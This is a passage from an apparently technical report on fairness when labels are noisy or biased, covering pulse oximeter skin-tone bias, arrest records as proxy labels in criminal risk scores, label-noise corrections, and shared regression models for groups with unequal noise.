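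A good correction would have to depend on the device and on measured skin tone. Subtracting a fixed amount from every Black patient's reading would overcorrect for those with lighter skin and cause more false alarms among them. It also wouldn't remove noise. In Benner and colleagues' figures, subtracting the 0.72-point difference in bias would lower Black patients' risk at a displayed reading of 94% from 14.0% to 10.7%, still above white patients' 7.2%.

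Averaging repeated readings reduces noise but not bias. Benner and colleagues cite work by Henry's team in which hidden low oxygen affected 6.2% of Black patients and 3.6% of white patients with one measurement, but 1.8% and 1.2% with several. The risk fell by about two-thirds in both groups, but a racial gap remained. Martin and colleagues recommend giving trends more weight than single readings, particularly for people with darker skin. Doctors can do this with existing devices, although it can't help a patient whose oxygen is already low at the first reading.

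### What regulators ask manufacturers to test

The international standard in force during EXAKT required tests on only ten people and used ARMS as its single measure of accuracy. A manufacturer could meet that standard with a device that missed low oxygen far more often in dark-skinned patients. Companies still advertise ARMS figures. *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor* (Pennic, 2026) reports 1.6% ARMS "across diverse skin tones". That total error is small, but one figure for everybody can't show whether the device reads higher for some skin tones than for others.

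ISS, Serbia's standards institute, records that the standard's 2017 edition was withdrawn on 10 April 2026 and lists its replacement. A contents list from DIN, the German standards institute, shows that the replacement has an annex on "pigmentation differential bias". ISO (2026) labels this annex informative, meaning that it offers guidance but sets no requirements.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed stricter tests in January 2025. Its draft guidance, *Pulse Oximeters for Medical Purposes* (2025), recommends testing each device on at least 150 healthy volunteers, with at least a quarter in each of three skin-tone groups. The root-mean-square error (ARMS) should be below 3%. The draft also adds a direct test of bias, in which the difference in average error between skin tones should be less than 1.5 percentage points when true saturation is above 85%, and less than 3.5 points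 when it is between 70% and 85%.

Martin and colleagues think the 1.5-point tolerance may be too generous, because it is at the top of the range they found in EXAKT. Even the device with the lowest relative risk in that study missed low oxygen 2.3 times as often in dark-skinned patients. In the made-up example, increasing the difference in bias from 1 point to 1.5 would raise the share of missed readings to 27% for dark skin, compared with 8% for light skin, while ARMS would be only 2.1. The draft requires statistical confidence that the difference is below the limit, so a device very close to 1.5 would usually fail, but one with a 1-point difference could still pass.

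The FDA had not finalised the guidance by early December 2026. Its *CDRH Proposed Guidances for Fiscal Year 2026* listed guidance on oximeters only as "under construction". Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, reports that finalising the guidance is now a second-tier priority for the fiscal year that began in October 2026, meaning the agency will do so if resources permit.

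Final guidance would still be voluntary, and the draft excludes oximeters sold for "general wellness". These include many of the oximeters sold in pharmacies and online, according to MedTech Dive. Manufacturers have often ignored similar advice. The FDA recommended testing on diverse skin tones in 2013, but Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the summaries for oximeters cleared since 2016 mention race, ethnicity or skin colour.

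## Arrest records as labels for predicting crime

There is no test for crime like the blood test that shows when an oximeter is wrong. American courts use risk scores such as COMPAS to help decide whom to detain before trial, how to sentence people and when to grant parole. The courts want to know whether someone will offend again, but developers have to train the scores on arrests. An arrest label can be wrong in two ways. In the notation used earlier, m is the share of offenders with no arrest and f is the share of non-offenders with one.

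### How often an offence leads to an arrest

Fogliato, Kuchibhotla and colleagues (2023), in *Estimating the Likelihood of Arrest from Police Records*, combined two sources to estimate how many violent offences in the US lead to an arrest. A police database for 2006–2015 lists offences known to police and whether each led to an arrest. A national survey asks people about crimes against them, including crimes that never reached the police. The researchers used the survey to estimate how likely each kind of incident was to reach the police, then weighted each police record by the inverse of that probability, so an offence with a 50% chance of reaching the police counts as two. They chose violent crime because victims usually see the offender and can describe the offender's race.

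| | Sex offence | Robbery | Aggravated assault | Simple assault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offences that reach the police: Black offenders | 21% | 55% | 63% | 47% |
| Offences that reach the police: white offenders | 19% | 51% | 60% | 45% |
| Known offences that lead to arrest: Black offenders | 22% | 17% | 40% | 38% |
| Known offences that lead to arrest: white offenders | 24% | 33% | 56% | 50% |
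| All offences that lead to arrest: Black offenders | 5% | 9% | 25% | 18% |
| All offences that lead to arrest: white offenders | 5% | 17% | 34% | 22% |

Overall, 21% of violent offences by white offenders and 17% of those by Black offenders lead to arrest. Arrest as a label for a violent offence therefore has a false negative rate of about 79% for white offenders and 83% for Black offenders.

Much of the racial difference comes from the circumstances of the crimes. For example, police are more likely to make an arrest when the offender is the victim's partner or relative. After adjusting for these circumstances, Fogliato and colleagues found that white offenders had 23% higher odds of arrest for robbery, but there was almost no racial difference for assaults or sex offences. The adjusted figures help to show whether police treat similar offences alike, but someone auditing a risk score needs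 the unadjusted figures, because an offence that doesn't lead to an arrest is missing from the label whatever the reason.

The estimates assume that similar crimes are equally likely to become known to the police in the survey and in the places the database covers. The figures for sex offences are very imprecise. The estimated racial gap also depends on the statistical model. *On the Validity of Arrest as a Proxy for Offense* (2021), an earlier analysis of violent crime in 16 states, showed that a badly specified model can get even the direction of the gap wrong.

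These are rates per offence, whereas a risk score predicts whether a person will be arrested at all. If each offence has an independent 20% chance of leading to arrest, someone who commits five offences has a 67% chance of being arrested at least once. The label therefore misses occasional offenders more often than frequent ones, even within one racial group.

Researchers know much less about arrests of people who committed no offence. Police data don't identify wrongful arrests, so neither of these studies could estimate how often they happen or whether the rate differs by race.

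### When heavier policing makes the records more complete

For violent crime, the unadjusted arrest rates only slightly support the usual claim that records are less complete for the disadvantaged group. The opposite is probably true for drug crime. *Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* cites surveys in which white Americans are at least as likely as Black Americans to use or sell drugs, yet Black Americans are more than twice as likely to be arrested for drug offences. If those surveys are right, the records miss a larger share of white drug offenders. By contrast, the Sentencing Project's *One in Five* compares arrests with victim surveys and self-reports and finds that higher arrest rates among people of colour correspond to higher offending for certain violent crimes and, to a lesser extent, property crimes.

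More complete arrest records can still harm the group they describe. Suppose that 20% of people in each of two groups commit a drug offence. Police arrest 20% of offenders in the lightly policed group and 40% in the heavily policed group. They also arrest 1% of non-offenders in the lightly policed group and 3% in the heavily policed group. The overall arrest rates are then 4.8% and 10.4%, so a model trained on arrests would rate the heavily policed group as more than twice as risky. The heavily policed group's labels have fewer false negatives but more false positives, and about 23% of its arrested members are innocent, compared with 17% in the other group.

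Heavier policing also affects the features. Many pretrial tools add up recorded markers such as past arrests, convictions and missed court dates. *The Likelihood Ratio Wall* (2026) models what happens when one group collects more of these markers because of police attention rather than higher risk. Suppose a tool flags anyone with at least two of three independent markers. If non-offenders have a 10% chance of each marker in one group and a 20% chance in the other, the false positive rate is 2.8% in the first group and 10.4% in the second, almost four times as high.

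### An audit on incomplete labels

Missing arrests can make a model look unfair when it isn't. Suppose that 40% of people offend in each of two groups, and a model flags 80% of offenders and 20% of non-offenders in both. In group A, police arrest every offender. In group B, they never arrest 30% of offenders, and an offender's chance of escaping arrest doesn't depend on the flag. Nobody in either group is wrongly arrested. For 1,000 people in group B, the true counts are:

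| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offended, arrest | 224 | 56 | 280 |
| Offended, no arrest | 96 | 24 | 120 |
| Did not offend | 120 | 480 | 600 |

The actual false positive rate is 120 out of 600, or 20%. The auditor can't tell the second row from the third, so they count 216 flagged people among 720 apparent non-offenders and report a rate of 30%. They correctly report 20% for group A, so the audit shows a 10-point gap between two groups whose actual rates are equal.

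The measured false negative rate in group B is 56 out of 280, which is the correct 20%. But according to the arrest records, only 51% of flagged people in group B offended, when the true figure is 73% in both groups. An auditor who looked at both the false positives and the arrest rates of flagged people would probably conclude that the model is too harsh on group B. If group B escapes arrest because police patrol its neighbourhoods less, the audit would favour the group that already gets away with more offences.

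### Forcing equal error rates on wrong labels

A court that believed this audit might try to close the gap by withdrawing a third of group B's flags at random. The measured false positive rate would fall to 20%, matching group A. In reality, the model would now flag 53% of group B's offenders and 13% of its non-offenders. This would create a real gap between the groups, because group B's actual false negative rate would rise from 20% to 47%, and the model's accuracy for the group would fall from 80% to 73%.

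A group-blind model is even more constrained, because it can't treat the two groups differently. Let it flag a share t of offenders and a share p of non-offenders in both groups. In group A, the measured false positive rate is p. In group B, a sixth of the apparent non-offenders are really offenders, so the measured rate is:

(5/6) × p + (1/6) × t

This equals p only if t equals p. The model therefore passes the audit only if it flags offenders no more often than anyone else, which makes it useless.

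Wang and colleagues proved a similar result for rules that require equal true positive rates. They considered two identical groups, one with correct labels and one whose labels are wrong equally often in both directions. Some people recorded as positive in the second group are actually negative, so the measured true positive rates can match only if the model treats positives and negatives alike. Predictions also get worse for the group with correct labels, because both groups share the model.

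Real groups are not identical, so the damage is usually less extreme. Wang and colleagues tested the effect on a standard census dataset by flipping 30% of women's labels. Forcing the model to have equal true positive rates on these labels reduced its accuracy from 92% to 88% for women and from 80% to 73% for men, whose labels were unchanged. The false positive rate for men rose from 47% to 84%.

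### A loss that corrects for the errors

If the error rates are known, a developer can change how the model learns from each label. Training searches for the model with the lowest total loss, where the loss is a penalty for a wrong prediction. For a given prediction about one person, let L₁ be the loss if that person offends and L₀ the loss if they don't. The developer can't see which applies, so they need two replacement losses: C₁ for someone with an arrest and C₀ for someone without one. On average, these should equal the true loss for offenders and for non-offenders:

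(1 − m) × C₁ + m × C₀ = L₁

f × C₁ + (1 − f) × C₀ = L₀

The first equation holds because an offender has an arrest with probability 1 − m and no arrest with probability m. The second does the same for non-offenders. Solving the pair gives the loss that Wang and colleagues use:

C₁ = [(1 − f) × L₁ − m × L₀] / (1 − m − f)

C₀ = [(1 − m) × L₀ − f × L₁] / (1 − m − f)

Each group has its own m and f. For offenders, the expected corrected loss is (1 − m) × C₁ + m × C₀. The L₀ terms cancel, leaving L₁ × (1 − m − f) / (1 − m − f), which is L₁. The same calculation gives L₀ for non-offenders. The corrected loss is therefore unbiased for every prediction, and with enough data the model that minimises it also minimises the true loss. This requires m + f to be below 1 and the chance of a label error to depend only on someone's group and whether they offended.

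In group B, m is 0.3 and f is 0. If a wrong prediction costs 1 and a right one costs 0, the corrected losses are:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Arrest | −0.43 | 1.43 |
| No arrest | 1 | 0 |

Using the arrest records without correction, the developer would count 216 + 56 = 272 errors. The corrected total is 224 × (−0.43) + 56 × 1.43 + 216 × 1 = 200, which is the true number of errors. The negative loss offsets the 96 flagged offenders wrongly counted as false positives.

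We can correct the audit's false positive rate in the same way. For every 70 offenders with an arrest there are 30 without one, so if 224 flagged people have arrests, about 96 other flagged people offended without being arrested. Subtracting those 96 from the 216 flagged people without arrests leaves 120 false positives. In the whole group, 280 people have arrests, so about 120 others offended without being arrested. That leaves 600 non-offenders and a false positive rate of 120/600, or 20%.

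Wang and colleagues propose a different correction for error rates, but it fails in this example because it assumes that, among people with the same recorded label, the model's flags are unrelated to who actually offended. Among people in group B with no arrest, the model flags 80% of the offenders and only 20% of the others. Their formula would leave the false positive rate at 30% and change the true positive rate from 80%, which is correct, to 65%. The corrected loss doesn't depend on this assumption.

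### Where the error rates come from

The best source for the error rates in arrest records is validation data, such as a confidential survey of offending that researchers can link to those records. Victim surveys can supply average rates for violent crime. But the rates have to be accurate, particularly when most offences go unrecorded. If 8% of a group have an arrest, there are no false arrests, and m (the share of offenders with no arrest) is 0.80, then 40% of the group offend. With an m of 0.75 the figure is 32%, and with an m of 0.85 it is 53%. A high m also gives each arrest a large weight in the corrected loss, so a few unusual cases can change the model.

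Mistakes in the assumed rates affect fairness as well as accuracy. In the audit example, an auditor who assumed that 20% of group B's offenders had escaped arrest would report a false positive rate of 25%. One who assumed 40% would report 12.5% and conclude that the model favours group B. Wang and colleagues prove that small errors in the rates, and in the fractions that contain them, have only a proportionally small effect on the training loss. This is less reassuring when 1 − m − f is close to zero, because a small error in m then changes those fractions a lot.

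Without validation data, Wang and colleagues estimate the error rates by confident learning. They train a model on the recorded labels, then look for people whose label conflicts with the model's confident prediction, such as someone with no arrest whose predicted risk is at least as high as the average among people with arrests. They use the share of such cases in each group to estimate its error rates.

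They tested the whole approach on the COMPAS data. They treated the recorded arrests as true, flipped between 10% and 55% of the labels depending on race, sex and the original label, and checked the predictions against the original labels. All the models in the table also had to limit the gap in error rates between Black men, Black women, white men and white women, measured as the largest difference in true or false positive rates between any two groups.

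| | Original labels | Flipped labels, no correction | Corrected with true rates | Corrected with estimated rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any rearrest: accuracy | 66.0% | 53.7% | 65.7% | 58.8% |
| Any rearrest: gap | 5.9% | 12.9% | 0.9% | 2.5% |
| Violent rearrest: accuracy | 60.2% | 52.2% | 53.1% | 55.4% |
| Violent rearrest: gap | 0.4% | 7.2% | 4.8% | 7.8% |

The correction worked well for rearrest in general but much less well for violent rearrest, where correcting with the estimated rates left the gap slightly larger than no correction did. The experiment also can't show that the approach works on real arrest data, because the researchers created the errors and made them random within each group. *Systematic analysis of the impact of label noise correction on ML Fairness* (Oliveira e Silva, Soares and colleagues, 2023) used artificial errors in the same way to compare six methods of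 relabelling data. The method that reduced discrimination most also lost predictive performance.

### Detecting errors without true labels

More fundamentally, a researcher using confident learning can't tell a group with a 40% risk whose records miss 30% of cases, as in the earlier example, from a group with a 28% risk and perfect records. Both groups show a 28% risk in the data, so telling them apart requires an extra assumption, such as that some people are almost certain to offend.

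Recent work on medical and other images has this limit too. In *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation*, Parikh, Frank and colleagues (2026) use confident learning to audit outlines that people have drawn around objects such as skin lesions. They train a model on part of the data, apply it to the rest and find the pixels where its confident predictions differ from the outline. They use the share of these pixels to estimate the size of the label error in each group, and the direction of the differences to tell whether annotators tended to draw the outlines too large or too small.

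Parikh and colleagues describe the results as proxy signals, because the model may itself be wrong. For one set of skin images with no second outline to check against, they say that differences between lighter and darker skin can't be attributed to label error alone. Their remedy also needs a reference group with cleaner labels. They can choose this group automatically by picking the one the model learns most easily, but its images may simply be easier. Arrest data would be harder still, because if police consistently overlook offences in one neighbourhood, a model trained on their arrests will learn to predict few arrests there, and its confident predictions will match the wrong labels.

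Another option is to collect several people's judgements of each case. Averaging these judgements works well when people's mistakes are independent, but not when they share a prejudice. Suppose each person predicts reoffending for 55% of Black defendants and 45% of white defendants, and they vote independently. A majority of 25 such people would predict it for about 69% and 31%, widening the gap from 10 percentage points to 38.

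Singer, Gruffaz and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Fair Aggregation of Crowdsourced Noisy Labels using Demographic Parity Constraints*, prove that majority voting can amplify shared bias in this way. They also show that the gap between groups in the share of positive labels approaches the true gap as the crowd grows, provided that enough members are competent to outweigh the rest. For smaller crowds, their method starts with the estimated probability that each label should be positive. It then raises the usual 50% cutoff for one group and lowers it for the other until the gap is within a chosen limit, while losing as little accuracy as possible.

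They tested this on people's predictions about COMPAS defendants and on ratings of toxic online comments, and report better results than earlier methods. The constraint is convenient because it can be checked without true labels. But the two groups should have equal shares of positive labels only if they truly reoffend equally often, which can't be determined from the votes. If the true rates differ, the method will replace some correct labels with wrong ones.

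### When the error rates are unknown

A sensitivity analysis tests how much the conclusions could change if a given number of offenders were missing from the arrest records, so the auditor doesn't have to choose a single error rate. Suppose the auditor knows that 120 offenders in group B have no arrest, but not whether the model flagged them. If it flagged all 120, the true false positive rate is 96 out of 600, or 16%. If it flagged none, the rate is 216 out of 600, or 36%. The false negative rate could be anywhere from 14% to 44%. The figure of 20% for both rates comes from assuming that arrest doesn't depend on the flag.

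*Fairness Evaluation in Presence of Biased Noisy Labels* derives bounds of this kind and applies them to COMPAS. To keep the analysis simple, it assumes no false arrests and that only white defendants have hidden offences. The recorded data show a higher false positive rate for Black defendants and a higher false negative rate for white defendants. Under these assumptions, no number of hidden offences can shrink both gaps at once. If 12% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, the two groups would have the same reoffending rate, but the gaps would be larger than recorded for most ways of distributing those people across the scores.

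Other conclusions about COMPAS are much more fragile. Its AUC, which measures how well a score ranks people, is about 0.69 for both races. If 5% of white defendants were hidden reoffenders, their true AUC could be anywhere from 0.63 to 0.76. COMPAS also passes a standard test of equal calibration, but 20 hidden white reoffenders would make it fail if they all scored 8 out of 10. That pattern is extreme, but even with a limit of roughly 10% hidden at each score, it would take only 30.

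A risk model that is miscalibrated for rearrest could still be well calibrated for reoffending, because some offences never lead to arrest. In sentencing data from Pennsylvania, a model seemed to overestimate white offenders' risk of rearrest compared with Black offenders' risk. It would pass the same calibration test for reoffending if 6.9% of white reoffenders had escaped arrest and all the Black reoffenders had been caught. Few violent offences lead to arrest, so a difference of that size is easy to believe. If it exists, lowering white offenders' scores to match the arrest data could make the predictions of actual offending worse.

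The bounds are reliable only if the auditor sets realistic limits. *The Fragility of Fairness* (2024), which repeats part of this analysis with a more general method, warns that unrealistic assumptions can give "a false sense of security".

### Modelling offences and arrests together

Sensitivity bounds allow for extreme patterns that few people would expect. A Bayesian measurement model instead treats offending as an unobserved quantity and combines the data with outside knowledge about how offences lead to arrests. Mikhaeil and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated example in which police patrol some neighbourhoods more heavily. In simplified form:

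offending = β × policing + other causes

arrests = α × policing + γ × offending + noise

Here β describes how offending varies with the level of policing, α is the direct effect of policing on arrests, and γ is the effect of offending on arrests. Substituting the first equation into the second shows that a regression of arrests on policing estimates α + γβ. If the estimate is 0.5, policing may produce all of the extra arrests (α = 0.5 and β = 0). Or heavily policed areas may have more crime, with policing itself adding no arrests (α = 0, γ = 0.5 and β = 1). More arrest data can't distinguish between these explanations.

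The researcher therefore has to supply fairly precise prior estimates of β, γ and the spread of offending. The researcher can then use the data to determine α and the amount of noise and, if arrests are measured at two times, how strongly past offending predicts later offending.

A simpler response is to leave the neighbourhood out of the model. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (2026) quotes Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel's argument for doing so when a model predicts arrests in place of criminal behaviour. Suppose two people each have two past arrests, but one lives in a heavily policed area and the other in a lightly policed one. Police catch more of the offences committed in the first area, so the person there has probably committed fewer offences but is more likely to be rearrested. Including the neighbourhood therefore improves the prediction of arrest, but it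 raises the predicted risk of the person who has probably offended less.

In the simulation by Mikhaeil and colleagues, dropping the neighbourhood variable improved predictions of offending, and using the measurement model improved them further. But the researchers knew how they had generated the data, whereas a model of real data needs outside knowledge. Victim surveys could supply some of it for violent crime. Drug offences usually have no victim to interview, so researchers would have to rely on self-reports, which may also contain errors that differ by group.

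## Fitting one regression to two groups with unequal noise

Even when every outcome is recorded correctly, one group's outcomes may be harder to predict than another's, and whoever fits a shared model must decide how closely it should fit each group. Fallah and colleagues study this decision for linear regression. They assume that everyone must have the same model, because US law often discourages lenders and employers from using separate ones. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, as usually read, bars lenders from using different models for different races or sexes, for example.

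### One slope for everyone

Suppose that a model predicts an outcome from one feature, which has an average of zero. Each group has its own true slope β, its own feature variance v and its own outcome noise, with variance σ². If the shared model has slope b, a group's mean squared error is:

error = v × (b − β)² + σ²

The part that depends on b is the group's avoidable error, which would be zero if the group had its own model. The σ² term does not depend on the slope.

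In the main example below, the feature has a variance of 1 in both groups. Group A has a slope of 1 and a noise variance of 1, while group B has a slope of 0.5 and a noise variance of 4.

Fallah and colleagues describe the decision with a welfare weight, λ, a number between 0 and 1 that says how much group A's error counts. Group B's error counts 1 − λ. The best shared slope minimises λ × error in A + (1 − λ) × error in B, and calculus gives:

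best slope = [λ × v(A) × β(A) + (1 − λ) × v(B) × β(B)] / [λ × v(A) + (1 − λ) × v(B)]

With equal weights (λ = 0.5), the best slope in the example is 0.75. Outcome noise doesn't appear in the formula, because it adds the same amount to a group's error whatever the slope. A wrong slope adds more error in a group whose features vary more, so the formula includes each group's feature variance. If group B's feature variance were 4 instead of 1, the best slope would fall to 0.6, even with equal weights. With several features, covariance matrices replace the variances and the formula has the same form.

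The welfare weight is separate from the number of people in the data. If 90% of the population belongs to group A, a weight of 0.9 on group A counts each person's error equally, while a weight of 0.5 counts the two groups equally. A researcher can collect extra data about group B without giving its errors more weight.

### Estimating the slope when feature variances are known

A lender may know the features of every applicant but the repayment outcomes of only a few borrowers. It can then estimate the feature variances almost exactly, but the slopes remain uncertain. For this case, Fallah and colleagues' estimator fits an ordinary regression to each group separately, then puts the two estimated slopes and the known variances into the formula.

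Sampling error raises the weighted error above its minimum. If the feature's variance is also 1 in each sample, the expected increase is:

expected loss = λ² × σ²(A) / n(A) + (1 − λ)² × σ²(B) / n(B)

With 100 people in each group and equal weights, this is 0.25 × 0.01 + 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.0125. The loss doesn't depend on how different the two slopes are, because a larger difference changes the compromise between them without making it harder to estimate.

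Fallah and colleagues prove that no other estimator has a lower worst-case loss than theirs. They first calculate their estimator's expected loss, which is the same for all true slopes. They then use the fact that an estimator's worst-case loss can't be smaller than its average loss over any distribution of true slopes. They choose a bell-shaped distribution centred on zero and bell-shaped outcome noise, because the best estimator in that setting is easy to work out. It shrinks each estimated slope towards zero, much as the employer in the hiring model shrank test scores towards the group mean.

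Shrinking helps less as the true slopes become more spread out. For group B alone, the slope estimated from 100 people has a variance of 4/100, or 0.04. Shrinking lowers the average loss to 0.0385 if the true slopes have a variance of 1, but only to 0.03998 if they have a variance of 100. As the distribution widens without limit, the lowest possible average loss rises towards the loss of Fallah and colleagues' estimator, so no estimator can guarantee a smaller loss. An analyst with good reason to think the slopes are modest could still do better by shrinking.

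Within each group's regression, it is better to divide the sample covariance between feature and outcome by the feature's sample variance, even though the population variance is known and used elsewhere. A sample's features may by chance vary more or less than the population's, and dividing by the sample variance cancels the effect of this on the estimated slope. Dividing by the population variance leaves an error that grows with the true slope, so the worst-case loss has no limit.

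### Estimating the feature variances as well

If the feature variances are also unknown, Fallah and colleagues use weighted least squares, which minimises the weighted error in the sample. This adds a new kind of loss. Even if the analyst knew both true slopes, a feature variance of 1.2 in group A's sample and 0.8 in group B's would give a slope of 0.8 instead of 0.75.

The weighted error rises by only 0.0025 because the changes in the two groups nearly cancel. Group A's avoidable error falls from 0.0625 to 0.04, while group B's rises from 0.0625 to 0.09. Each of these changes is roughly ten times as large as the change in the weighted error, but someone who monitors only the model's overall accuracy could easily miss them.

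The extra loss grows with the square of the difference between the groups' slopes and disappears when the slopes are equal. Fallah and colleagues prove that, under some conditions on the features and the size of the slopes, no estimator can improve on weighted least squares by more than a constant factor. They find similar effects in logistic regression, which is more commonly used for yes/no outcomes.

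They also ran simulations with 15 features, repeating each one 100 times. With 30 people per group, sampling error raised the average prediction error more in the group whose features varied more. When the features varied equally but one group had 50 people and the other had 30, sampling error raised both groups' average errors by about the same amount. Both groups had a noise variance of 1 in these simulations, so they don't test the effect of unequal noise.

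Another simulation compared the analyst's intended welfare weight with the weight implied by the fitted model's errors. Small weights came out larger than intended, and large weights came out smaller. An analyst who wants to favour one group strongly will therefore tend to get a model that favours it less than planned. The effect was slightly stronger when the analyst also had to estimate the features' covariances.

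### Weighting by inverse noise variance

Statistics textbooks instead recommend handling unequal noise by weighting each observation by one divided by its noise variance. In the example, each person in group B would count a quarter as much as each person in group A. With samples of equal size, this is the same as choosing a welfare weight of 0.8 for group A.

| | Equal weights | Inverse-variance weights |
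|---|---|---|
| Both slopes equal: variance of the estimated slope | 0.0125 | 0.008 |
| Slopes of 1 and 0.5: fitted slope with unlimited data | 0.75 | 0.9 |
| Slopes of 1 and 0.5: avoidable error in group A | 0.0625 | 0.01 |
| Slopes of 1 and 0.5: avoidable error in group B | 0.0625 | 0.16 |

If both groups have the same slope, inverse-variance weighting benefits both. With 100 people per group, it reduces the variance of the estimated slope from 0.0125 to 0.8² × 0.01 + 0.2² × 0.04 = 0.008. If the slopes differ, weighting moves the fitted slope towards that of the group with less noise. Group B's avoidable error more than doubles, and a larger sample would not remove this increase.

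The choice therefore depends on how far apart the slopes are. If they differ by D, inverse-variance weighting raises the average avoidable error by 0.09 × D² and reduces sampling error by 0.0045. It lowers the average error only if D is less than about 0.22, and it helps group B only if D is less than about 0.11. With 1,000 people per group, the reduction in sampling error is smaller, so these limits fall to about 0.07 and 0.03.

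Some of the earlier cases suggest when weighting towards the less noisy group would be safe. Blattner and Nelson's separate credit models for minority and non-minority borrowers were much alike, roughly as equal slopes would imply. In the 1973 survey of men's jobs, schooling still brought Black men less job status after correction for errors, so this weighting could do real harm.

### When the noisier group always has the larger error

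A shared model can't always be accurate and also equally accurate for both groups. Liang, Lu and Mu (2021), in *Algorithm Design*, describe the available choices with a fairness-accuracy frontier. A pair of group errors is on the frontier if some model can produce it and no other achievable pair has lower errors for both groups and a smaller difference between them.

The frontier's shape depends on whether each group has a smaller error than the other under the model that suits it best. If so, the inputs are "group-balanced", and moving along the frontier always lowers one group's error and raises the other's. Otherwise the inputs are "group-skewed", and the frontier has an extra stretch along which both groups' errors rise while the gap between them narrows.

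Fallah and colleagues give a condition for balance in the linear model. Under group B's own best slope, its error is just its noise variance, and group A's error is its own noise variance plus v(A) × (β(A) − β(B))². Group B's error is therefore no larger than group A's if:

σ²(B) − σ²(A) ≤ v(A) × (β(A) − β(B))²

The same condition must hold with the groups swapped, so the difference in noise variance must be no larger than the harm to a group from using the other group's best slope. In the example, the noise variances differ by 3 and that harm is 0.25, so the condition fails. It would hold only if the slopes differed by at least 1.73.

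| Shared slope | Error in group A | Error in group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best for A) | 1.00 | 4.25 | 3.25 |
| 0.75 (equal weights) | 1.06 | 4.06 | 3.00 |
| 0.5 (best for B) | 1.25 | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| 0 | 2.00 | 4.25 | 2.25 |
| −2.25 | 11.56 | 11.56 | 0 |

Group B has the larger error even with the slope that suits it best. Lowering the slope below 0.5 narrows the gap only by making predictions worse for both groups. The errors would be equal only at a slope of −2.25, and the model would then predict low outcomes for the people in both groups who tend to have high ones.

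An analyst who could use group membership would have a less absurd option. The analyst could keep group B's best slope, with its error of 4, and make group A's predictions bad enough to raise its error from 1 to 4, though group B would gain nothing. Than proves more generally that if even the best rule leaves one group with some error, a rule with equal errors must have an overall error at least that large. In this example, the overall error would be at least 4, compared with an average of 2.56 at a slope of 0.75.

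Liang and colleagues take no position on whether anyone should want to equalise errors this way. They show that someone who values equality for its own sake might accept higher errors for both groups if the inputs are group-skewed, but never if they are group-balanced. Hospital patients in either group seem unlikely to agree to higher errors for both.

Noise in the features can also skew the inputs. Liang and colleagues suggest that this may happen when hospitals record medical data more accurately for high-income patients. In the blood pressure example, the less reliable readings have the larger error (2, compared with 1.25) even at the slope that fits them best. Taking more readings would reduce the larger error without harming anyone.

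In real data, the slopes and noise variances are unknown. *Inference for an Algorithmic Fairness-Accuracy Frontier* (Liu and Molinari, 2024) develops methods for estimating the frontier from a sample and measuring the uncertainty in the estimate.

### Training for the worst-off group

A popular way to protect disadvantaged groups is to train a model to minimise the largest group error, a method called group distributionally robust optimisation, or worst-group training. It works as people expect if the groups are about equally noisy. For instance, if group B's noise variance were 1.1, worst-group training would produce a slope of 0.65 and an error of 1.12 for both groups.

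With a noise variance of 4, group B has the larger error at every slope above −2.25. Worst-group training therefore minimises only group B's error, which gives a slope of 0.5. Compared with a slope of 0.75, this lowers group B's error by 0.06 and raises group A's by 0.19. Freni, Fries and colleagues (2025) make the more general point, in *Maximum Risk Minimization with Random Forests*, that the noisiest group can dominate training under squared error.

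They propose minimising the largest regret, where a group's regret is its error minus the lowest error that any available model could achieve for it. In the linear example, regret is the avoidable error, and the slope that minimises the larger of the two regrets is 0.75 however noisy group B becomes. *Minimax Regret Learning for Data with Heterogeneous Subgroups* (2024) also subtracts each group's lowest achievable error. *Taking a Moment for Distributional Robustness* (2024) credits Agarwal and Zhang with the argument that using regret prevents training from unduly favouring a group because it is noisy. In that paper's test on celebrity photographs, a regret-based method produced less regret than worst-group training when the groups had different amounts of noise, but slightly more when the researchers added no noise.

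Regret is harder to use because nobody knows the lowest achievable error in advance. In *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness*, Konti, Tschand and colleagues (2026) estimate this error for groups of patients who have had different medical tests, by training models on each group alone and testing them on held-out patients. In most of their experiments they lower the estimate by a margin for uncertainty, because an estimate that is too high would hide some of the group's avoidable error. They report cutting the worst group's loss by up to 79% compared with earlier methods, but that figure reflects their whole framework, which also lets groups learn from each other's data.

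Regret, the error left after subtracting a group's lowest achievable error, can hide error caused by unequal data. Konti and colleagues prove that adding tests can lower a group's lowest achievable loss but not raise it, if the model can ignore useless tests. So if a hospital orders fewer tests for some patients, regret leaves out the resulting extra error, even though the hospital could reduce it by ordering the tests. Regret is a sensible target for someone fitting a model to fixed data, but a hospital deciding what data to collect should look at the full error.

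### How many people to sample from each group

The formula for expected loss also shows how to divide a fixed number of people between the groups. Adding one person to group A reduces the loss by about λ² × σ²(A) / n(A)², and adding one to group B reduces it by about (1 − λ)² × σ²(B) / n(B)². If one of these were larger, moving a person into that group would help, so at the best split they are equal. Taking square roots gives:

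n(A) / n(B) = [λ × σ(A)] / [(1 − λ) × σ(B)]

With equal welfare weights, this means sampling each group in proportion to the standard deviation of its noise. Out of 200 people in the example, about 67 should come from group A and 133 from group B. Survey statisticians have used a similar rule, called Neyman allocation, since the 1930s. Unlike inverse-variance weighting, sampling this way takes more data from the noisier group B and gives its errors full weight.

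The rule reduces the expected loss by a modest 10%, from 0.0125 with equal samples to 0.01125. If group B's noise had four times the standard deviation of group A's, the reduction would be 26%. The rule also assumes that every person costs the same to sample, which may not be true if members of one group avoid institutions that keep records.

If the feature variances differ, each side of the ratio must also be multiplied by the standard deviation of that group's feature. Fallah and colleagues tested this version in simulations with known covariances. The theoretical best share for one group was about 73% of the sample, and the simulated loss was lowest at about 71%.

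When the covariances had to be estimated, the best split of samples between the groups depended on how much their slopes differed. It was close to the split the rule recommends when the slopes were similar, and shifted towards equal samples as they moved apart. The analyst then needs a good estimate of both groups' feature variances to find the right compromise, even if one group's errors count for more.

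### What more data cannot fix

Better sampling reduces only a small part of group B's error. The table breaks down that error for a slope fitted with equal weights and known feature variances.

| Source of group B's error | 100 people per group | 1,000 people per group | What would reduce it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome noise | 4 | 4 | New, informative features |
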